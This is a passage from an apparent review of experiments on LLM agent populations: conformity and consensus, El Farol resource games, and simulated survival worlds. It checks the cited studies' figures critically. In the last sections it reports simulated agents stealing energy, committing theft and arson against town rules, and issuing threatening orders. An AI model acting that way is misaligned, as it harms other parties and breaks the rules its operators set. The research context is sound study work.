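Physicists use the same equation for a simple model of a magnet, in which each atom points up or down and tends to align with the rest. Heat makes the atoms flip at random, so a hot magnet loses its alignment. A strong majority force corresponds to a low temperature. The analogy lets researchers predict a whole population's behaviour from one measured number, but it does not imply that agents and atoms align for the same reasons. *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion* (Dolan, 2026) quotes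 De Marzo as saying that every model tested followed this law, but in the preprint GPT-3.5 Turbo sometimes went slightly against the majority.

### How large a group can agree

A majority force above 1 can sustain a majority, but unanimity takes more. When everyone agrees, the next agent to choose will dissent with a probability of about $e^{-2\beta}$. A group of $N$ agents can therefore expect about $Ne^{-2\beta}$ dissenters, which is less than one only if

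$$\beta>\tfrac12\ln N.$$

With a majority force of $\beta=2$, a group of 20 will often be unanimous. In a group of 1,000 with the same force, about 20 agents will dissent at any moment, so the group will almost never be unanimous. The force required for unanimity rises from about 1.5 for 20 agents to about 3.5 for 1,000.

For most models in the study, the measured force also fell as the group grew. De Marzo and colleagues define the critical group size as the size at which the force falls to the required level. The time to reach agreement grows slowly below that size, in proportion to the logarithm of $N$, and exponentially above it, so larger groups are unlikely to agree in any practical period.

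| Model | Critical group size |
|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | About 30 |
| GPT-4o | About 80 |
| GPT-4 Turbo | About 1,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Above 1,000, the largest group tested |

More capable models generally had larger critical sizes. De Marzo and colleagues compare these sizes with Dunbar's number, an estimate of how many relationships a person can maintain, which they put at about 200. The comparison is loose because people in a group of that size know one another, while these agents saw only a list of random names and letters. People also coordinate through language, institutions and shared goals, as ScienceAlert notes.

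Failing to reach consensus is also different from a coalition splitting. Two groups that merely hold different opinions are clusters, not coalitions. With $\beta=2$ and 1,000 agents, the experiment still counts as a failure if 98% of the group agrees. The dissenters aren't a faction, because the agents have no memory and their prompts don't include their own current opinion. An agent that dissents now is therefore no more likely than any other to dissent next time.

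De Marzo and colleagues repeatedly divided a population of 150 Llama agents into smaller groups, including one of 25 that quickly agreed. If a group had not agreed after an average of ten updates per agent, the researchers separated its members by opinion and ran the procedure again on each part. No agent decided to leave a group, although Dolan's statement that large groups "split into smaller factions" could give that impression.

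The agents responded to one another, so this counts as coordination by observation. De Marzo uses "coordination" more narrowly. He told Dolan that majority-following is "a basic ingredient of coordination, not coordination itself", because it involves no division of labour or reasoning about other agents' intentions.

### A limit on agreement or on counting?

The critical size may depend more on how agents read a list than on the group itself. *Poor Man's Agentic Modeling* (Itkin, 2026) measured the majority force again with six models, some of them newer. Claude Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 detected weak majorities in lists of every length tested, so Itkin found no critical size for either. The force still fell with group size for GPT-4o, GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3 70B.

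Itkin then added the number of supporters of each opinion to GPT-4o's prompt, and both the decline and the critical size disappeared. This suggests that GPT-4o had failed to identify slight majorities in long lists, rather than becoming less likely to follow the majorities it did identify.

De Marzo and colleagues had considered this explanation and found no major difference in performance on simple counting tasks as lists grew longer. Itkin also found that GPT-4o's answers did not get worse with length when the prompt asked only which opinion was more common. The results are compatible if the model can judge a long list when told to, but does so less reliably when asked which opinion to support. In that case, an operator could greatly increase the size of the largest group that can agree by giving agents a shared running total, and could reduce it by removing the total.

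Itkin's estimates of critical group size, about 900 for GPT-4o and 1,600 for GPT-4 Turbo and Llama 3.3, cannot be compared directly with the earlier estimates by De Marzo and colleagues, who used the stricter condition for unanimity. Itkin defines critical size as the point where the majority force falls to 1 and even a lasting majority becomes impossible. DeepSeek's majority force stayed at about 1.9 in groups of every size, so Itkin lists its critical size as infinite, but it would be about 45 under the stricter condition. Itkin's work is also a single-author preprint, and its method overestimates the force in small groups.

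### When larger groups become more predictable

Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) obtained what looks like the opposite result in *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*. In their naming game, two agents from a larger population meet at random and each chooses one of two words. Both gain 100 points if the words match and lose 50 if they don't. Each agent remembers its last five meetings and knows nothing about the rest of the population.

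To study thousands of agents with less computation, Flint and colleagues extracted each model's probability of choosing each word for every possible memory. They then simulated agents that followed these probabilities, and the results closely matched those of direct runs with the models.

Nearly all populations reached consensus, and larger ones did so more predictably. For GPT-4o agents choosing between "White" and "African", the probability of settling on "African" was:

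| Number of agents | Probability |
|---|---|
| 3 | 0.599 |
| 10 | 0.720 |
| 100 | 0.981 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 |

A few chance matches early on can decide the outcome in a small group, but they average out in a large one, so a slight collective tendency prevails. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from 2 agents for Llama 3.1 with "short" and "tall" to about 10,000 for Qwen with "Black" and "White".

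De Marzo and colleagues gave each agent a list that grew with the group, while Flint and colleagues' agents remembered five meetings however large the population was. De Marzo and colleagues also used meaningless labels and shuffled them to remove bias, whereas Flint and colleagues chose words likely to reveal it. Size therefore made agreement harder in the first study and the choice of word more predictable in the second, although large Llama populations in the second study often failed to agree on whether to use "old" or "young", and "less" or "more".

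Group size can reverse a preference. Individual Llama agents favoured "straight" over "gay", but populations of six or more tended to settle on "gay". Flint and colleagues call this collective misalignment, meaning that the group departs from its members' individual preferences, not from human values. Splitting a group of ten Llama agents into two groups of five might therefore change the word they usually settle on.

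The GPT-4o figures also suggest that isolation could produce different conventions without any rivalry. If they start without a shared convention, two separate groups of three would settle on different words 48% of the time, since $2\times0.599\times0.401=0.48$, and two groups of 100 would do so about 4% of the time. If a communication failure divided a new population into small groups, a later observer might mistake these accidental differences for tribal ones. A population that had already agreed on a convention might keep it after its groups lost contact.

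### Agreement that outlasts its cause

Conformity can also keep a population holding an opinion that most of its members would not choose alone. De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*, studied nine models whose agents followed the majority but also had their own preferences. According to Dolan, they tested 100 pairs of opinions on subjects such as environmental policy and social justice. Groups of 50 sometimes stayed for a long time with an opinion that conflicted with their members' preferences or safety training.

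A hypothetical example shows how this can happen. Adding a constant inside the $\tanh$ can represent an agent's own preference, just as it represents an outside pull on a magnet in physics. With $\beta=2$ and a constant of 0.2 in favour of opinion A, an agent that sees an even split chooses A about 60% of the time. But if nearly everyone already holds B, the pressure to conform outweighs this preference, and more than 96% of the population will continue to hold B.

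The researchers also added a few agents that always supported the unwanted opinion. Enough of these could convert the others, which kept the new opinion after those agents left. In the hypothetical example, suppose a population of 50 has settled on A. On average, ten agents that always choose B would not overturn the majority, but twelve would, and the rest would stay with B after the twelve left.

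This resembles the lag between a threat and an alliance in the landscape model. If a group held an unusual opinion, a researcher would need its earlier messages to learn whether a few agents had pushed the group toward it.

### What happens under stress

None of these studies exposed an established group to scarcity, an outside threat, lost communication or the loss of members and then recorded whether it merged or split. Guo and colleagues came closest by varying the coordination cost between runs. As they raised the multiplier in their formula from 0.10 to 0.20, the average group shrank from 2.4 agents to 1.8 and accuracy fell from 0.83 to 0.76, while the stability rate rose from 70.1% to 74.8%. The shock-sharing example also predicts smaller groups when communication costs more. But the cost stayed the same throughout each run, so no group had to respond to a change. It is also unclear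 how the agents would have noticed the difference between runs, since their prompt did not state the costs.

The age of the models is another limitation. Guo and colleagues used versions from 2024 and expected newer ones to be more consistent, but did not test this. De Marzo's critical sizes come from models of similar age, and Itkin's results for Opus 4.8 and GLM-5.2 suggest that those limits may not apply to newer models.

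To study the effect of lost communication, researchers could let 1,000 agents agree on an option, then show each agent only the opinions of 20 neighbours. Most of the older models followed the majority more strongly in smaller groups, so agreement within each neighbourhood might become firmer. Neighbourhoods could still come to disagree with each other if a few agents in one of them changed their opinion by chance and the rest followed. Comparison with a control population whose agents still saw everyone's opinions would show whether the loss of contact caused the difference.

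## Experiments on agents competing for a scarce resource

Agents in the consensus experiments succeeded by making the same choice, but that can be the worst outcome for everyone when agents compete for something only some of them can have. Neil Johnson, who also worked on the fusion-fission models of insurgency, reports in two studies, one with Dhwanil Mori, that such agents divide into "tribes".

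### The El Farol game

The economist W. Brian Arthur introduced the standard version of this problem in 1994 and named it after a bar in Santa Fe. In his original version, as described by Challet, Marsili and Ottino in *Shedding light on El Farol*, 100 customers decide independently whether to go to a bar with 60 seats. No forecast that everyone shares can be right, because if all the customers expect a crowd, nobody goes, and if they all expect an empty bar, they fill it. According to *Statistical mechanics of socio-economic systems with heterogeneous agents*, Arthur argued that people's expectations must therefore diverge.

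In the general game, $N$ agents decide each round whether to request a resource that can serve $C$ of them. If no more than $C$ agents ask, those that asked score +1 and those that held back score −1. If more than $C$ ask, the resource is overloaded and the scores reverse. An agent that stays away from an overloaded resource therefore scores +1, even though it gets none of the resource. The capacity ratio, $C/N$, measures how scarce the resource is.

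A simple benchmark is for each agent to request access independently with probability $C/N$, which makes average demand equal to capacity. With four agents and a capacity of two, this probability is 1/2, and three or four agents request access in 5 of the 16 equally likely outcomes, an overload rate of 31.25%. Two pairs that took turns would use every place and never overload the system, but the agents would have to coordinate to do this.

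### Seven small models

Johnson (2026), in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes*, studied seven agents that ran on six small language models, with GPT-2 used twice. The models had 124 to 410 million parameters, small enough to run on a car or a medical device without an internet connection. Each round worked as follows:

1. The model received recent attendance figures, such as "3,1,2,4,", and gave a probability for each possible next number from 0 to 7.
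2. A program outside the model added up the probabilities for 0 to $C$. The sum, $p_{\text{LLM}}$, was the model's implied probability that demand would fit within capacity.
3. The program combined this with the agent's disposition $p$, a number between 0 and 1, to get the probability of a request:

$$p_{\text{eff}}=p\,p_{\text{LLM}}+(1-p)(1-p_{\text{LLM}}).$$

4. A random draw with that probability decided whether the agent asked for access.

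Suppose an agent's model predicts a 30% chance that demand will fit within capacity. A pure follower ($p=1$) makes a request 30% of the time, and a pure anti-follower ($p=0$) makes one 70% of the time. An agent with $p=0.5$ makes a request half the time, whatever its model predicts.

Johnson compared five levels of sophistication:

| Level | Models | Disposition | Tribes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Identical, treated as coin tosses at $C/N$ | Fixed | No |
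| 2 | Identical | Adapts | No |
| 3 | Different | Fixed at 1 | No |
| 4 | Different | Adapts | No |
| 5 | Different | Adapts | Yes |

Adaptation changed only the agent's disposition, in small random steps, and not the language model. Johnson calculated the first two levels mathematically. For each of the other levels, he did 20 runs of 500 rounds at every capacity from 1 to 6, each with a different random seed, and discarded the first 50 rounds of each run.

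At level 5, an agent built up loyalty to its tribe according to how well they performed together. If its loyalty fell below a threshold, it defected to the tribe that best matched its current disposition. In the run Johnson illustrates, with a capacity of 2, all seven agents started in one tribe. Within about 50 rounds they had split into three agents with high dispositions, three with low ones and one on its own. This 3+3+1 split was the usual result, although the single agent occasionally joined one of the groups of three to make 3+4. Tribes kept merging and splitting, but their sizes stayed much the same.

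The agents first split into tribes during the rounds that Johnson discarded, so his overload figures describe populations that were already divided. He also held capacity constant within each run and presents 3+3+1 as typical without linking it to a particular capacity. In his account, scarcity changes the effects of tribes, but he does not show that it creates them.

### Whether the blocs fit

At low capacities, level 1, where agents tossed coins, caused the least overload and level 2 the most. At capacities of 4 or more, levels 4 and 5 did best. The curves crossed near a capacity ratio of 0.5, and Johnson found the same crossover with 11 and 15 agents.

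He attributes it to whether the tribes fit within capacity. If two blocs of three always do the opposite of each other, three of their agents ask in every round. The single agent may also ask, so demand is always 3 or 4. This always overloads a capacity of 2, never overloads a capacity of 4, and overloads a capacity of 3 only when the single agent asks.

Johnson also argues that level 5 overloads less than level 4 when the resource is scarce because tribes cap the variance of demand at $3^2+3^2+1^2=19$, compared with $7^2=49$ for a single herd. The sum of squares is correct, up to a constant factor, if each bloc acts as a unit, independently of the others. If the two blocs of three oppose each other, their changes cancel out and only the single agent's choice varies.

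A smaller variance also doesn't always reduce overload. The next table gives overload rates for hypothetical populations, calculated from the rules of the game and not taken from Johnson's results. In the first four populations, every agent asks for the resource half the time, so demand averages 3.5.

| Capacity | One herd of seven | Independent blocs of 3, 3 and 1 | Seven separate agents | Opposed blocs and a single agent | Coins set at $C/N$ |
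|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 75% | 94% | 100% | 26% |
| 2 | 50% | 75% | 77% | 100% | 32% |
| 3 | 50% | 50% | 50% | 50% | 35% |
| 4 | 50% | 25% | 23% | 0% | 36% |
| 5 | 50% | 25% | 6% | 0% | 36% |
| 6 | 50% | 13% | 1% | 0% | 34% |

Demand becomes steadier from left to right across the first four populations. This makes overload more frequent at a capacity of 2, because a steady demand of 3 or 4 stays above capacity, and rarer at a capacity of 4. Johnson's results fit the opposite of his argument. Tribes may have made demand more variable than it was at level 4, which would reduce overload under scarcity and increase it under abundance.

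The crossover doesn't require tribes either. Seven independent agents that each request the resource with probability 1/2 overload the system more often than agents that use probability $C/N$ when the capacity $C$ is 3 or less, and less often when it is 4 or more. At a capacity of 1 they overload it 94% of the time, close to the 91.5% that Johnson reports for level 5. Any population whose average demand stays near half its size will probably show a similar crossover. Johnson notes that demand at level 5 stayed around 3 to 4 even when more capacity was available, so the low overload under abundance came partly from agents leaving capacity unused.

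The size of the tribes' effect is less clear. Johnson reports in the main text that tribes reduced overload by 11.9 percentage points for seven agents at a capacity of 2, but a caption gives the same figure for 15 agents at a ratio of 0.40, with a standard error of 0.9. The caption is probably right, since dividing 11.9 by 0.9 gives about 13, close to the test statistic of 13.6 reported in the text for 15 agents. With 15 agents at a ratio of 0.67, however, tribes increased overload by 8.9 points.

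Johnson's claim that some agents profit from collective failure depends on counting an agent as a winner when it goes without the resource while others overload the system. At a capacity of 1, followers in the tribal population won 84.2% of rounds, while the system overloaded in 91.5%. They can therefore have won at most 8.5% of rounds by getting the resource, and must have won at least 75.7% by going without it. Going without is an advantage if a failed request wastes a car's battery power, but the car still needs to charge.

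### Larger models and more overload

Johnson anticipates the objection that GPT-2 is a poor guide to modern agents. He replies that such devices would use small models, and he cites an earlier study with larger ones. Mori and Johnson (2026), in *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, ran the game 43 times with three or four agents, a capacity of one or two, and 30 to 100 rounds per run. They counted an agent once for each run it took part in, for a total of 154 agent instances. The agents knew $N$ and $C$, saw recent attendance and tried to maximise their own scores. Prompts gave many of them a personality, such as optimist, contrarian or risk-averse. The agents could not communicate and did not know that the others were language models.

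With four agents and a capacity of two, the larger models (GPT-4 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.5) overloaded the system in 72.5% of rounds, and the smaller ones (GPT-3.5 Turbo, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude 3 Haiku) in 53.8%. Agents deciding by coin toss would overload it in 31.25% of rounds.

The coin-toss benchmark shows what a planner could achieve, however, and these agents were playing for themselves. In this game, an agent wins by asking if at most one of the other three asks, and wins by holding back if all three ask. If each agent asks with probability $q$, the two options are equally good when

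$$(1-q)^3+3q(1-q)^2=q^3,$$

which gives $q\approx0.65$. This is the game's symmetric equilibrium, in which no agent can gain by changing its own probability, and it produces an overload rate of about 57%. The smaller models' 53.8% is therefore close to what self-interested players would produce without making any mistakes. The larger models still did worse.

The comparison between sizes is weak, as Mori and Johnson acknowledge. Their runs also differed in personalities and in how they added randomness, and they report no confidence intervals for the two rates. Personality alone had a large effect. In runs with three larger-model agents and a capacity of one, overload was 25% when all three were risk-averse, 70% when they were contrarians, 81% when they were trend-followers and 89% when they were optimists. A different mix of personalities could easily account for the 19-point gap between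 sizes.

Another of their results also conflicts with the 72.5% figure. They sorted all 154 agents into three behavioural types. One type had 42 members, including 19 of the 20 agents in the four-agent, larger-model runs, and its members contributed to overload in an average of 20.6% of rounds. At a capacity of two, at least three of the four agents must ask to cause an overload, so an overload rate of 72.5% would require the 20 agents to contribute in at least 54% of rounds on average. Even if the type's other 23 members never contributed, these 20 agents could not have averaged more than 48%. Unless the two results come from different runs, at least one of them must be wrong.

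Other studies give little support to the idea that larger models are generally worse at sharing. In *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (Sinishaw, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), copies of the same model played single-round games without communicating. The hardest games were those in which the copies had to choose differently, and several small open-weight models came close to the worst possible result. The two commercial models, Gemini 3.5 Flash and GPT-5.6 Luna, did well in the two-player versions, and size did not predict success among the other models.

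Mori and Johnson suggest that larger models reason more alike and so act together. If every pair of agents has a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of demand grows by a factor of $1+(N-1)\rho$, the same factor that reduces many copies of a model to little more than one independent answer. But their most overloaded runs can be explained without correlation, because the three optimists may simply have asked too often. The optimists scored about 2.98 on their measure of diversity, on which completely uncorrelated agents score 3. Three agents that each independently asked 80% of the time would overload a capacity of one in about 90% of rounds.

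### Tribes by rule and tribes by label

"Tribe" has a different meaning in each study. Johnson's tribes are groups within a single population, formed by a rule he wrote that puts agents with similar dispositions together. He gave the seven agents evenly spaced dispositions from 0 to 1, so three were high, three low and one exactly in the middle from the start, which matches the 3+3+1 partition. Johnson reports that one agent joined agents from another model family instead of its closest relative. He takes this as evidence that disposition mattered more than lineage, but his grouping rule would also produce this result.

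Johnson acknowledges that the tribal behaviour comes from an external layer, and that it is an open question whether agents would form similar groups by themselves. He also reports that the crossover held when starting dispositions were random, which helps support the overload results but doesn't answer the objection about the grouping rule. He cites a human experiment on this type of problem by J. R. Leady, in which people imitated one another but did not split into opposing groups.

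Levels 4 and 5 used the same random seeds and differed in whether agents could sense tribes, so comparing them can show how programmed grouping affects overload. But tribe members in the game cannot help one another or refuse help to outsiders, so the tribes are not coalitions in the sense used here.

Mori and Johnson's tribes are not groups within a population at all. A statistical procedure sorted agents from all 43 runs according to measures such as how often they asked and how long they went without the resource:

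| Type | Agents | Share of rounds with a request | Average longest wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opportunistic | 74 | 84.5% | 35.0 rounds |
| Aggressive | 42 | 58.6% | 10.6 rounds |
| Conservative | 38 | 20.0% | 73.5 rounds |

The types are clusters of agents that behaved similarly, although the paper's title refers to tribalism. No run had more than four agents, so most members of a "tribe" of 74 never met. The types also partly reflect the prompts. Of the risk-averse agents, 58% were conservative, while almost three-quarters of the optimists and trend-followers were opportunistic. Mori and Johnson acknowledge that the types may depend on how they worded the prompts, and that the longest waits cannot be compared between runs of different lengths.

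*Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem* (2025) placed 20 communicating agents in a spatial version of the game. According to Mori and Johnson, the agents formed social groups through their messages, and attendance settled slightly above the bar's capacity. Communication therefore did not eliminate overcrowding, although the study did not compare the agents with a random benchmark.

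### When capacity changes

Capacity stayed the same throughout each run in both Johnson studies, but it changed during the experiment in *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026). Sixteen agents each had one job to complete on one of two servers within four rounds. Server B could process two jobs per round. Server A was down for the first two rounds and then recovered with room for six, but the status report was two rounds out of date and still listed it as unavailable.

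To test whether agents would discover A's recovery, the researchers used a program to send every agent to B for two rounds and then let the remaining twelve choose. Claude Haiku 5.5 and GPT-6 Luna never tried A in 1,152 decisions unless the prompt explained that A might recover. Agents that rely on old information can therefore prolong a shortage after its cause has gone.

In another test, nine agents had one round left and saw a record of a successful request at server A. Seven requests to A and two to B would have completed eight jobs. GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Haiku 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 sent almost every valid request to A, which completed about six jobs and left B idle. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite favoured B, the smaller server, and completed 4.88 jobs on average. Agents choosing independently, with the best possible probability of picking A, would have averaged 7.40 jobs, which none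 of the models reached.

Nine agents that had been using B switched to A at the same time. They had identical prompts and could not see one another's current choices, so this was not necessarily a coordinated realignment, though it could look like one from the choices alone. Ezaki and colleagues estimated each model's response probabilities from some groups, then predicted how many jobs other groups completed by assuming that agents chose independently. In the 34 conditions where choices varied, the average prediction error was 0.056 jobs. The researchers tested only average results, but coordination was not needed to explain them.

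Differences between agents' prompts can reduce crowding. Each agent's prompt included a random number with no explanation of its purpose. When all nine agents in a group received the same number, GPT-6.1 Sol completed 5.12 jobs on average, compared with 7.25 when each received a different one. The two conditions used the same set of prompts and produced almost the same total number of requests to A (160 and 158 out of 216), so the improvement came from mixing different prompts within each group. Gemini also improved, but Haiku chose A every time.

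Whether crowding did harm depended on capacity. When six jobs were left, all of them fitted on A, so crowding did no harm. When the researchers instead cut A's capacity to three, the record of success raised Luna's share of requests to A from 36.1% to 90.7% and reduced completed jobs from 4.71 to 3.75. This supports Johnson's point that the same behaviour can be harmless or harmful depending on how capacity compares with demand. It also shows that a crowd can overload a resource even when there are no tribes.

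### Crowds that look like rival camps

A lasting division can also arise without alliances. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) had 50 copies of GPT-5.4 mini choose between two identical roads each day. A road took 60 minutes if half the agents used it and almost 100 if nearly all of them did. When agents received a tip about which road had been less crowded the day before, they divided fairly evenly and averaged 64 minutes. When the researchers added a sentence warning that many other drivers might follow the tip, about 96% of the agents crowded onto one road and stayed there, and the average rose to 95 minutes.

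At a typical split of 47 to 3, any agent on the busy road could have cut its journey from 95 minutes to 26 if it alone had switched. The crowd was therefore not Nash-stable, yet it lasted throughout every 100-round run. The crowd depended on the message. When the researchers replaced the tip and warning with the previous day's travel times, at least 96% of agents chose the other road the next day. Claude and Gemini models also avoided the recommended road more often after the warning, but did not settle on one road in the same way.

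In groups that included people, the people increasingly took the road that the agents avoided. With 15 agents and 5 people, the agents' trips averaged 80 minutes and the people's 44. The agents were all reacting the same way to a warning, and the people were taking advantage of the empty road, so a map of who used which road would have wrongly suggested two camps.

The format of shared information can matter as much as its content. In *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize* (2026), the same researchers placed agents on a circle, where they could move forward, move back or stay. GPT agents aligned when they read numerical summaries of the others' positions but not when they read histograms. At one of the two interaction strengths tested, Claude agents did the reverse. Johnson's agents saw attendance only as a string of digits, so his overload rates might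 also change if attendance were shown in another format.

### Advice for designers

Johnson recommends that seven electric cars sharing two charging stations run "identical cheap firmware". With five stations, he would invest in diverse models that learn, but not in the ability to sense tribes. The first recommendation is easy to misread, because the identical agents that did well at level 1 chose at random with the right probability already set, while the identical models that adapted at level 2 did worst. The second recommendation is based only on overload. If seven cars make three or four requests on average, one or two of the five stations stand idle while some cars go uncharged.

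Mori and Johnson suggest having a language model set the overall probability of a request, or decide which users have priority, and leaving each individual decision to a random draw. This avoids the crowding that occurs when agents reason alike, but it works only if the probability is updated as capacity changes. In the server experiment, if the probability had been set from the outdated report, no agents would have gone to the recovered server.

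Ezaki and colleagues recommend giving agents different inputs or roles and checking the resulting demand against capacity and deadlines rather than looking for unanimity. In a test of random assignment, they told agents with low random numbers to use server B and the rest to use server A. Sol and Haiku followed the rule exactly but averaged only 7.46 of the eight possible jobs, because the number of agents sent to each server varied by chance. A coordinator that could see all the pending jobs might assign them one at a time and keep track of the remaining places. The researchers propose comparing an AI coordinator with an ordinary scheduling program given the same information, to see whether coordination requires a language model.

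## Simulated worlds in which agents must survive

In repeated games such as El Farol, researchers set the capacity of a resource, and agents can only request it or hold back. In simulated worlds, agents can move around, remember, talk, trade and build things, and in most of these worlds they can die. Their actions also affect how harsh the world becomes. If one agent burns down a library or steals a neighbour's savings, others face a shortage that the researchers didn't plan. This makes causes harder to identify, because a quarrel between two groups can produce both a shortage and the split that follows it.

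### Groups that form through conversation

The simplest of these worlds is a spatial version of the El Farol bar problem. In *Emergent Social Dynamics of LLM Agents in the El Farol Bar Problem*, Ryosuke Takata, Atsushi Masumori and Takashi Ikegami put 20 GPT-4o agents on a 50-by-50 grid with a bar in the middle. The agents couldn't die, and their prompt described the bar without setting a task. At each of 1,000 steps, an agent moved one square or stayed put, sent a message to agents within five squares, and rewrote its short memory. Agents inside the bar also learned whether it was comfortable, which meant that it held fewer than 12 agents. They couldn't exchange messages with agents outside.

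Early on, some agents went straight into the bar while others gathered outside and talked about waiting for company. Many of those outside went in later. Over ten runs, the agents consistently clustered before the bar became crowded. The researchers measured clustering from the agents' positions, so the result does not depend on an AI judge's opinion of what counts as a group.

Changing only the word "bar" to "library" led most agents to walk in separately without gathering first. The groups therefore depended on what GPT-4o had learned about bars from its training text, not only on the space or the crowding limit.

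Crowding was a stress that changed during each run, although the agents caused it themselves by entering the bar. Once the bar was crowded, "stay" fell from 76.5% to 42.4% of actions inside and rose from 39.0% to 81.2% of actions outside. The researchers interpret the rise as agents waiting for space, but agents outside could hear about the crowd only from agents that had come out. The bar also took time to fill, and by then the agents outside may have been staying to talk.

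An additional run with different starting positions came closest to a split under stress. The agents gathered outside, entered the bar together and talked. Several subgroups then left in a coordinated way, which made the bar comfortable for the rest. Because messages did not cross the wall, leaving also cut these subgroups off from the agents inside. This happened in one run, with no matching run in which the bar had room for everyone, so crowding may not have been the cause.

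### Scarcity, abundance and shared objects

Agents can starve in *TerraLingua* (2026), a grid world from Cognizant AI Lab and the University of Texas at Austin. Each run starts with 20 agents, each with 50 units of energy. An agent loses one unit per step and regains energy by stepping onto food. It dies when it runs out of energy or has lived for 100 steps, so a population can last only if its members reproduce. An agent can give energy to a neighbour, take energy from one, or use some to produce offspring. Agents can also leave written objects, such as food maps or rules, which others can read, edit, carry away or destroy.

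The researchers tested eight conditions with five runs each, all using a small DeepSeek model. Each run lasted up to 3,000 steps but ended early if every agent died. In the core condition, food was scarce and concentrated in a few places, and agents saw only the present step, their last action and a short note to themselves. The table shows average survival in six of the eight conditions.

| Condition | Difference from the core condition | Average survival, in steps |
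|---|---|---|
| Core | None | 1,671 |
| Inert objects | Agents could not read objects after creating them | 2,251 |
| No motivation | The prompt gave only physical rules | 1,590 |
| Long memory | Agents saw the last 20 steps | 755 |
| Abundance | Agents saw the last 20 steps, and food was plentiful and evenly spread | 419 |
| Creative | The prompt urged agents to create and innovate | 108 |

The other two conditions removed the agents' personality traits and deducted ten units of energy for each new object. Populations in the creative condition barely outlived their first generation, because the agents kept writing and hardly foraged or reproduced.

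The researchers conclude that moderate scarcity and shared objects supported stable cooperation, while abundance led agents to defend territory. Groups with abundant resources had the highest rates of aggression, territorial conflict and displays of dominance, and some agents defending an area repeatedly took energy from others that entered it. The researchers argue that agents had less reason to cooperate when survival was easy.

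The long-memory condition is a better comparison for abundance than the core condition, because the agents' memory also differed between abundance and the core condition. Groups in the long-memory condition were also less aggressive than those under abundance, so memory alone does not explain the difference. But the amount and layout of food changed together, and either could have encouraged agents to guard an area. Agents in the abundance and long-memory conditions also gave energy away more often than agents in the other conditions, so abundance went with generosity as well as aggression.

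The evidence on shared objects is clearer, because the inert condition differed from the core condition only in that agents could not read one another's objects. Agents in the inert condition showed less altruism and took energy far more often. Their individual rate of aggression was 0.12 instances per agent, compared with 0.093 under abundance, so by this measure scarcity without shared objects was at least as hostile as abundance. Cooperation may have been stable in the core condition, but the inert populations survived longest, possibly because their agents had less to read and made better decisions.

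### Communities that span generations

To find communities, the researchers added up each pair's contacts over the whole run. A parental link counted as much as 20 messages, so a community could be largely a family. Thefts counted too, so a community could also contain enemies.

The inert condition had the most communities, 16.6 on average, and the condition where objects required energy had only 4. In most conditions, almost no agent belonged to more than one community. The overlap reached 5.3% where objects required energy, which the researchers take as a sign that the requirement encouraged agents to work across groups.

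They interpret the large number of communities in the inert condition as fragmentation. But a population that lasts 2,251 steps spans at least 23 successive lifetimes, so its first members cannot meet its last, and many of the communities may have existed one after another rather than at the same time. A fairer comparison would count communities over periods of equal length.

Members of a community were much more likely than outsiders to read its objects (40.6% compared with 6.0%). This could be favouritism, but an agent can read an object only after reaching it or receiving it from someone, so agents that lived nearby at the right time would have read more of the objects even if nobody had preferred insiders.

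One run produced what looks like a written power struggle. At step 2,603, an object carried an order for every agent to report to a certain location. Between steps 2,664 and 2,707, several manifestos urged agents to pursue their own goals and collaborate freely. By step 2,790, a new order threatened destruction for unauthorised collaboration. Two factions or a few individuals may have written these texts, as the published series does not show who wrote them. Showing that factions existed would require records of which agents obeyed the orders and whom they helped or attacked.

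The contacts are totals for a whole run, so the community counts cannot show whether groups merged, split or exchanged members. The food rules also stayed the same within each run, so no established group faced an experimental change in supply. Researchers could test the effect of scarcity by cutting the food supply halfway through a run and comparing who shared energy with whom before and after.

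### Five towns and four models

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026) describes five simulated towns, each with ten agents and more than 40 locations. Each town was planned to run for 15 days. Four towns each used a single model for all ten agents, and the fifth used a mixture of models.

An agent's energy fell constantly, and recharging it required credits. Agents started with three credits and could earn more by presenting their achievements to the others, who voted on which agents deserved a grant. They could also pay or rob one another. If 70% of the agents supported a proposal, it could change the town's constitution, create an agent or remove one. The rules prohibited assault, theft and arson, but the agents had tools for all three.

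| Town | Agents alive at the end | Voting | Crimes as a share of actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 332 votes on 58 proposals, 98% in favour | 0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | Moderate, with substantial opposition | 5.3% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | A few proposals | 4.6% |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | None | 0.4% |
| Mixed | 3 | Heavy, with little agreement | 0.04% to 4.2%, depending on the model |

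Crime did not determine survival. Every Gemini agent survived even though crime rose steadily, while the GPT-5-mini agents committed few crimes and all died. An agent could die only by running out of energy or being voted out. Since the GPT-5-mini agents never voted, all ten must have run out of energy.

The prompts encouraged some of the conflict. The town's "conflict mediator" had instructions to "manufacture productive conflict", and its resource strategist had instructions to use credits to build loyalty or destabilise rivals. Every agent also read that punching or intimidating others could increase its influence, along with a warning that violence was criminal. The crime rates therefore partly measure how each model handled conflicting instructions.

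Akkil and colleagues ran each configuration "several times", without saying how many, and report one run per town that they considered representative. They say the overall pattern was consistent across runs, but make no statistical claim about which model is better. A single run cannot show how often a Grok town collapses, or whether two Grok towns would differ from each other as much as a Grok town differs from a Gemini one. The ten agents in a town react to one another, so they are not ten independent tests. Akkil and colleagues also found that small differences on the first day grew into large ones by the second week, so an early accident could have a lasting effect.

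Some of the basic figures also conflict. An agent called Flora set 28 fires in the mixed town by one count and 56 by another. The Grok population supposedly died out within four days, but the daily count of its violations was still rising on the sixth date.

### When the models were mixed

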